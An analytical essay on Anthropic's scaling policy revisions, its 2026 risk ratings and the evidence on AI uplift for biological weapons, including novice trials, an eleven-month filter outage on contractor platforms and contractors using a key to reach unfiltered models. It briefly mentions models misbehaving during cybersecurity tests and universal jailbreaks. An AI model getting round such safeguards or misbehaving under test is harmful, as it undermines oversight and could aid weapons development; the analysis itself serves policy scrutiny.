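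This version addressed misalignment mainly through its AI research thresholds. If a model reached the first one, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. As late as October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) said that the policy had so far come into force primarily to address human misuse. For example, the level 3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 were aimed mostly at people with modest resources seeking chemical and biological weapons.

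The company then found it increasingly hard to show that its models were below the AI research threshold, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes on 10 February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this judgment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, instead of relying on such judgments alone. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy took effect, with sabotage as a separate threat. Radiological and nuclear weapons are not among the four threats.

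Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. The safeguards planned for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. And the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

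Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The goals are specific enough to check. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

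But a company that misses a goal hasn't broken a rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argues that it depends on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic had already stated explicitly in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this is a weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

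### The ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, renames the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and keeps the other three.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests |
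| Automated research and development | Very low | Low | Less confidence, because the most concrete tests no longer register gains in ability |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off on contractors' platforms for eleven months |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low | No change reported |

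Press accounts differ on how many ratings moved. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the new rating for known weapons, and a news story carried by the trading platform Webull gives a rating of "low" for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that only the ratings for misalignment and known weapons moved and that automated research stayed at "low". Anthropic's summary table in February rated automated research "very low", so the wording did change.

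The filter failure was a fact about Anthropic's safeguards, and it already existed when the company published its February rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since revised that rating to "low" as well. The misalignment change was more of a judgment call. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised the rating because of the uncertainty.

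These ratings also describe the risk that remains after safeguards, not how dangerous each threat would be without safeguards. In February, Anthropic rated known weapons lower than novel ones, but it protected its most capable model against requests for known weapons with real-time filters, vetting and other measures. Its main measure against novel weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do. If the filters fail, the rating for known weapons should rise even if the models have not changed, and this is roughly what happened.

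### What "low" does not tell the reader

Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these words in its February summary. To use invented numbers, one reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and another 1 in 100,000. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, the first reader should expect an average of a million deaths a year and the second 10,000. Both could agree with the rating but disagree by a factor of 100 about how much Anthropic should spend on prevention.

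"Low" could refer to the probability or to the expected damage, which is what Anthropic's first criterion is about.

Verbal risk ratings are also hard to combine. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from each of its priority threats was low. It therefore judged that the benefits to society of continuing to develop AI outweighed the risks, because doing so kept the company in a position to do various beneficial things. It noted that AI progress tends to speed itself up, a caveat it found hard to analyse. But four low risks can add up to a larger one. If each threat had a 1% chance of happening in a year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 4%. A reader cannot do this calculation with "low", "low", "low" and "low but not negligible", and so cannot check whether the benefits outweigh the total risk.

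The lack of numbers also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a rating is wrong. METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for that threat. In both cases METR could examine the argument but had no stated probability to compare with its own.

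People inside the company seem to have had the same difficulty. Anthropic published a review in which an instance of its Mythos 5 model compared the August misalignment section with internal messages and documents. The Next Web quotes the review's finding that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They may have disagreed about the evidence, or only about how much risk counts as "very low".

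Anthropic could give a wide range for each estimate, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year". More precise numbers could mislead, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate them from, but a range would let readers see whether a new rating reflects a higher estimate or just a wider range. The company already makes rough estimates of expected damage for some threats when it decides which to prioritize, and it could start from those.

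Outside review can compensate for some of this, depending on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Version 3.2 of the policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, request an outside review, but as of August it had not done so, according to The Next Web.

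Anthropic arguably deserves credit for publishing unflattering information at all. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he had been wrong and that the August report disclosed alarming things the company did not have to reveal. The disclosures are probably more useful to outsiders than the ratings, because a reader can draw conclusions from an eleven-month filter failure without knowing what a "low" rating means.

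### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. The more important change was to the novel weapons threshold, which a model used to reach if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May, a model has had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web, the company now says they may provide significant uplift to such attackers but do not meet the new one.

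Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat that worries it. This may be right, since "significantly help" is vague, and an expert might get significant help from a good literature search without becoming able to make a new pathogen. If the main obstacle is a shortage of specialists, a model that can replace a specialist matters far more than one that saves a specialist some time. But a company that has just learned its models may have crossed a threshold also has a strong incentive to notice flaws in that threshold.

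The threshold for automated research changed in a similar direction. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in version 3.1 Anthropic specified progress in capabilities. That is probably harder to reach. If, for example, half of all progress came from researchers and half from extra computing power, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 50%. Anthropic called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. In August it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

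When the company bound by a threshold also rewrites it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has corrected the threshold or weakened it. Neither revision proves bad faith, and a policy that allowed no corrections to badly worded thresholds would be worse. Anthropic could make the difference easier to tell by judging its models against both the old and new wording in at least one report after each change. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, Anthropic would have to explain why abilities beyond the old threshold were not dangerous enough to act on.

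## Known biological and chemical weapons: help for people without expertise

Every safety framework that frontier AI developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.) Anthropic acknowledges that the reason for this agreement isn't obvious, because LLMs are general-purpose and could help people do many other kinds of harm.

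### Why developers started here

The possible harm is enormous because a virus, unlike a bomb, can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to hit. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including deaths, illness and lost output. It also argues that defences against a pathogen are harder to build than defences against a cyberattack, and that an attack might come without early warning.

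The attacker is also easy to imagine, because people with modest resources do sometimes attempt mass murder, and a few terrorists have already used biological or chemical weapons. A developer doesn't have to speculate about its model's goals, as it does for misalignment. It can also measure uplift directly, so this risk meets OpenAI's "measurable" criterion more easily than most.

Within this category, developers pay more attention to biology than to chemistry. Anthropic expects that an attacker would have to carry out many chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. It gives nuclear and radiological weapons even lower priority because the main obstacle is getting the materials, which a model can't supply. All the trials described below concern biology, so they provide little evidence of how much a model would help someone make a chemical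 weapon.

Anthropic classes an attack of this kind as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and says that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is.

### Where a model might remove an obstacle

An attacker needs the intent to kill, knowledge of what to do, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the weapon. A model probably adds little to intent, but it could give some people the ability they lack. This matters because many more people might want to carry out such an attack than could do it today.

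A model could most obviously help with knowledge. Much of the relevant science is already online, but Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website can't answer questions when something goes wrong. A good enough model could sort the reliable information from the rest and help diagnose failures. Independently of AI, materials have become a weaker barrier, because laboratory supplies are cheaper and more standardised than they used to be and basic equipment is easy to buy. Knowledge and skill are therefore more important as obstacles, which makes help with them more dangerous.

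Laboratory skill is the disputed step. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use but find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye that a cell culture is unhealthy. If a novice can only learn this from a teacher at the bench, a chatbot will not help much. Release has the least public evidence of any step, and none of the trials below tested it.

Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months to carry out an attack and would have to ask a model dozens of questions along the way. It therefore worries most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards whatever the question. It admits that it isn't confident about this. Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could help a great deal, because an attacker might be stuck on only one step. If so, even brief lapses in safeguards would be more serious.

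### Tests on a computer

AI models now do better than most specialists on written tests of laboratory problems. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a difficult virology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared with 22% for human experts.

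Models can carry out technical tasks as well as answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that require biology, programming and the use of software tools over many steps. The leading models matched or exceeded experts. In a separate demonstration, a model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully carried out a common procedure.

These results describe the model working alone, whereas uplift is about what a person can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took computer-based biology tests, some with access to AI models and some with only the internet. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so most answers were still wrong. The largest gain was on a coding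 task, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. The exception was a set of long written virology tasks, on which novices with models scored 53% and the others 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic's trials come closer to what an attacker would do. The company gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic, the average score was 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with the more capable Claude Opus 4. Everyone in the Opus 4 group still made critical errors. A similar experiment by other researchers in 2023 found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, so Anthropic took its results as a sign that models had become more dangerous since then.

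But participants in these trials didn't have to make anything, so a plan can earn a good grade even if the person who wrote it could never carry it out.

### The trial of 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, paid for the trial and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

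The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together simulated producing a virus, using harmless substitutes. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those with AI access could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

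The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | No significant difference |
| Grew healthy cells (one of the core tasks) | 55.3% | 68.8% | Just short of significance |
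| Grew healthy cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | Significant |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row comes from an analysis that combines the evidence from all five tasks. The researchers chose it after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks. The interval ranges from success being about a quarter less likely with models to more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimate a probability of about 86% that models helped at all.

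Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Partial progress is relevant to the risk because an attacker who gets further before failing has more chances to fix what went wrong, but it is much weaker evidence than a difference in completed work would have been.

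The trial also turned out to be too small, because success rates were much lower than expected. Its design assumed rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were around 6%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

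It is unclear how much a moderate effect would matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Mowshowitz says that a figure like 1.42 doesn't worry him much, because his main concern is people doing things they previously could not do at all. Five people finished the core tasks with only the internet, so AI was not what made those tasks possible, although it might be for harder work.

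### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

The tests and the laboratory trial measured different things. Experts write the test questions, using the correct technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice with a failing experiment may not know which details matter or notice when the model's answer is wrong. This suggests that complete beginners are not the people models help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

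In the laboratory trial, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for assembling DNA. Participants with access to the models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although a picture is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less confident in them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

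The laboratory trial was too imprecise to show that its results conflict with the planning trial's. Its estimate is consistent with ratios up to 2.62, and the planning trial's ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53. The trials measured different outcomes, however, so this overlap does not show that they agree.

It is hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than these volunteers, because the trial made some things easier and others harder. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But they were not allowed to study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker could study freely and keep trying for years.

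### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

People who think tacit knowledge is decisive can point to the trial's main result, that almost everyone failed, even with eight weeks, a good laboratory and some of the best models. They might argue that if written advice were enough, the AI group should have done much better.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. They argue that developers who rely on the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard have a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical work to build a bomb. From this case and past attempts to document virus production, they identify what a technical project needs to succeed and argue that a model can describe it in words. They questioned three models from 2024 about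 recovering a live virus and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. Accurate instructions are necessary, but nobody in the study followed them, and the 2025 trial shows how much can go wrong when people carry out instructions. We can also learn little from one successful bomb-maker about how many others tried and failed, and chemistry does not require keeping cells alive. The example does show that a determined person can learn difficult practical work without a teacher, and eight weeks of paid sessions would not reveal that kind of persistence.

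The details of the trial support the RAND argument more than the main result does. More than half of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that had seemed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye. The harder tasks included assembling DNA, where the models' errors were about facts that could have been written down. So the trial does not show that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle.

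In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. It found no sign that its model helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without the model. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle much.

If people can pick up tacit knowledge from videos, an attack is easier than many experts assume, with or without AI. The absolute risk would then be higher, but the uplift from a model might stay modest. AI adds more if the remaining obstacle is a problem a model can solve, such as choosing the right materials or working out why an experiment failed. Models in 2025 were unreliable at choosing materials, but they are likely to improve. Robots could also reduce the need for manual skill, as the demonstration in *ABC-Bench* suggests, although a lone attacker would need access to one.

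### What is known about 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using a model released in 2026. The closest thing is a small planning trial in November 2026, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. The Beam group scored lower, with fewer plans earning any points and a lower top score.

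The trial suggests that Beam adds little danger beyond what Kimi K3 already provides, although it was too small for much confidence. It does not show how either model compares with the internet, so the result would look the same even if both provided a great deal of uplift. Reflection acknowledges that the trial leaves out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials, and says the company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

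Laboratory trials lag behind the models, as Anthropic noted when it rewrote its policy. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February. Developers also have less reason to run trials once they have decided to apply safeguards anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic said it reserves its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, because it still has to decide which level of protection those models need. For Opus 4.6, it therefore reused the planning trial result from Opus 4. This is a reasonable use of a testing budget, but it leaves the public with the least information about the models most likely to be dangerous.

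### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted stronger biological safeguards in 2025 before they had shown that their models were dangerous enough to need them.

Anthropic went first, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May. It had set the threshold for stricter protection at an uplift of 2.8 times in the planning trial. Opus 4 scored 2.53, but the average score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning the model. They found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but still made errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding. Anthropic decided that it could no longer confidently rule out significant help to people with basic scientific training, and activated the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It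 kept Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, under its ordinary protections.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as having High biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The case for acting early is that missing filters could contribute to a pandemic, which is far worse than slowing down some legitimate biologists and spending money on filters that prove unnecessary. Waiting for proof would also have taken a long time, and the proof might never have come. The 153-person trial began the month after Anthropic's decision, and Opus 4 was one of the models its participants could use. The results arrived nine months later and did not settle whether the model had crossed Anthropic's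 threshold.

But a precaution has to be targeted or it becomes hard to live with. Anthropic's filters check what users type and what the model writes in real time, and block a narrow class of information that could help with weapons. Some researchers need that information for their work, so Anthropic exempts vetted users. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them as well. (There was also a separate version for US government users with security clearances.)

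When a developer applies safeguards as a precaution, it has to show that they work, rather than that its models are too weak to help an attacker. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its best models potentially met the threshold for known weapons, though it was highly uncertain about this. Its rating for those weapons depended on the claim that its safeguards would keep attackers from getting persistent help.

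### Eleven months without filters

That claim was wrong for one large group of people. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and that they generated around 133 million exchanges. The group was roughly five times as large as the number of people outside government whom Anthropic had deliberately exempted.

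The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed conversations that the filters would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, and so could have got the persistent help that the February argument had ruled out.

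Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Employees read the remaining 62, along with a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had possible dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

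This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but a careful attacker could split a project into innocent-looking questions, and employees did not have to read conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The finding is also better evidence about the contractors than about the safeguards, because if none of the 50,000 was trying to build a weapon, nobody would have misused the model whether or not the filters worked.

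The larger effect was on Anthropic's estimate of its own reliability. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that a period with its filters down would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, only worse, and that it expected such periods to be rare, although one had already lasted nine months. The company later raised its February rating for known weapons to "low" because the report had not considered the contractor platforms. It also said the discovery made other unknown gaps of the same kind more likely.

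A second failure on the same platforms supports that view. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz concludes that if someone did get past the filters, there is a good chance they would have gone around them rather than defeated them. Anthropic pays outside hackers to find jailbreaks, but that bounty will not reveal places where the filters are switched off.

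## Biological research that could lead to new weapons

The filters that Anthropic left off for eleven months were meant to stop people from making existing kinds of weapons. A new kind would have to come from research, and most research on dangerous viruses and toxins aims to prevent or treat disease. A model that speeds up this research could save many lives but could also help someone make a weapon, and its developer often cannot tell which is happening.

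### Three situations that look alike

"Dual-use research" can mean a weapons programme that uses a model to help with its research, research whose purpose is unclear from the request, or legitimate research whose published results later help someone else develop a weapon.

Researchers in a weapons programme might ask a model to suggest hypotheses, criticise designs and interpret results. This is a form of direct misuse because someone in the programme wants a weapon, but the researchers making the requests may not know about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after a promotion.

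Some requests for help with biological research could serve either medicine or weapons development. For example, a team might want to know which genes let a virus evade the immune system. Someone designing a vaccine needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to make the virus resistant to vaccines. To tell them apart, an AI developer would have to find out who the team is, who funds its work and what it does next.

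Even that would not help when research is published, because the vaccine laboratory described earlier has nothing to hide, and the person who later misuses its method may be a stranger who has never used the model.

Research that could lead to a new weapon is harder to model than a novice asking for help with a known one. The novice's questions usually reveal the goal, and analysts already know roughly which steps the novice has to complete. A team working on something new has to design, test, produce and release it, and the team could fail at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to AI. The work could also take years, and the team may switch AI models several times in that period.

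It is also unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the model. Suppose a weapons programme would need six years to finish a weapon without AI and four years with it. If a war starts in year five, the programme has the weapon in time only because of the model. If the war starts in year eight, the programme would have had the weapon anyway. So the model's contribution depends on the date of a war, which nobody can predict by testing the model. For published research, an analyst would also have to guess how soon another laboratory would have found the same result.

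### A chain of unlikely events

In February 2026, Anthropic set out a threat model for novel weapons that mainly concerned moderately well-resourced weapons programmes. International agreements prohibit these programmes, but Anthropic cited a US government report as credible evidence that some operate in secret. It planned to consider small groups and individuals if models became capable enough to make them a plausible threat. In its account, a sufficiently capable model would contribute about as much as a team of world-class experts.

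For biological research to lead to a catastrophe of this kind, someone would have to make a well-resourced attempt to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, the attempt would have to succeed, and someone would have to release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the sequence highly unlikely. It still made this threat a priority because the damage could exceed that of almost any other threat it had considered.

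Anthropic gave no probabilities, so these numbers are invented. If there is a 10% chance of a serious attempt over some period, a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds and a 10% chance that a finished weapon gets out, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000. An AI model that doubles the chance of success raises this to 1 in 1,000. But governments are more likely to start a project they expect to work. If better odds also double the chance of an attempt, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1 in 500. An analyst who counted only the higher chance of success would miss two-thirds of the risk the model adds.

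Accidents matter because they can cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. A government might build a biological weapon purely as a deterrent and then lose control of it. A laboratory with no connection to a weapons programme could also lose control of a more dangerous version of a virus that it was studying for legitimate reasons.

The biggest gap in the threat model is the lack of detail about which kinds of AI help would matter most. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of these. Normally a developer finds the step at which an attacker would fail and then tests whether a model can help with it. Anthropic had the tests before it had identified that step, so it could treat the results only as general indications of risk.

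### What the tests found

The February results look alarming or reassuring depending on which tests one reads. Scores in the table are out of 1.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative engineering of harmless biological agents | 0.60 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Difficult puzzles in analysing biological data | 0.62 | 0.57 for people |
| Routine processing of genetic data | 0.73 (the earlier Opus 4.5) | 0.62 for experts |
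| Six computational tasks involving pathogens | Passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper one on three | No human score |
| Plans by PhD-level experts, using the model, for reconstructing a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | Anthropic's criterion for ruling out the danger was at least 1.8 |
| Reports by PhD-level experts, using the model, on new biological procedures | Some worried some of the expert graders, but none worried all of them | None |
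| Two days of questioning by experts in bioengineering and biosecurity | Made research faster and broader, but did not reliably produce new ideas | None |

The model beat people on tests with a clear score but did worse when experts judged a long piece of work. The experts who questioned it found it good at summarising papers and producing many ideas quickly. They also found that it invented citations, was overconfident and had poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing. Because of these limitations, Anthropic rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. It thought the rating would hold even if every developer had similar models and practices.

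Giving the longer tasks more weight is reasonable because designing a weapon is a long task. But the count of critical failures is hard to interpret. A plan with five serious errors will not work as written, but a funded team with a laboratory and several years could find and correct some of them. That trial also concerned an existing virus, so it is at best indirect evidence about designing a new one. Anthropic had also removed some relevant material from the model's training data, though it conceded that a sophisticated group that stole the model might be able to undo this with further training.

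Poor judgment was still the main limitation in April, when Anthropic assessed the more capable Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the assessment, the model tended to propose overcomplicated approaches and could not reliably tell which plans were workable.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1. ("CB" stands for chemical and biological.) The reviewers agreed that the model probably could not replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. But they pointed out that the finding rested mainly on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the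 model might have scored higher with a larger budget. Anthropic had given outside organisations early access to check other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers found this highly concerning, because the finding depended so much on subjective judgments that only Anthropic could examine.

### What counts as crossing the line

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its novel weapons threshold from whether a model could significantly help attackers to whether it could substitute for scarce human expertise. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new wording.

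In the footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and people who recently earned PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to enable this team to do everything from designing an agent to spreading it, when without the model the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

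OpenAI draws its lines in different places.

| Threshold | Who the model helps | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with experts | Significant progress towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19 |
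| Anthropic, since May 2026 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Completing a novel weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could make a biological threat by itself using connected laboratory equipment. The rest of that level concerns what an expert could do with a model, while Anthropic's threshold concerns a team that cannot find the right expert. Under its 2025 rule, OpenAI would stop developing a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of biological work, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

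Anthropic's threshold now covers weapons as damaging as COVID-19, whereas in February they had to be far worse. But a model has to contribute much more than before to meet it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, Anthropic called the revision a clarification, not a substantive change. That description understates the change, because the models in Anthropic's August risk report may well have met the old wording but not the new one.

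Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. For instance, a government that already employs the specialists does not need a model to replace them, but a model could still help it check many more designs or shorten each round of experiments. Anthropic seems to accept that this is dangerous. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that frontier models could accelerate state weapons programmes, but acceleration alone would not cross the company's threshold.

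Mowshowitz also thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it is harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why it should not count. He would allow revisions, but would set a much higher bar for them, especially when a decision is pending. In this case the new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. He still expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

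### Five research projects

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people used its models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published evidence like this before. Anthropic found the cases through its ordinary monitoring, and none involved its most capable models.

| Research | Who used the model | What is known of the purpose | What happened |
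|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Virologists, through a platform that hid where they were | A state grant proposal, apparently from civilians, for work at a military institute | Filters blocked the proposal, but Claude later helped edit the research |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | A plan in its early stages, useful for spotting dangerous natural strains or for creating one | Weeks of help with planning, analysis and writing, all from weaker models |
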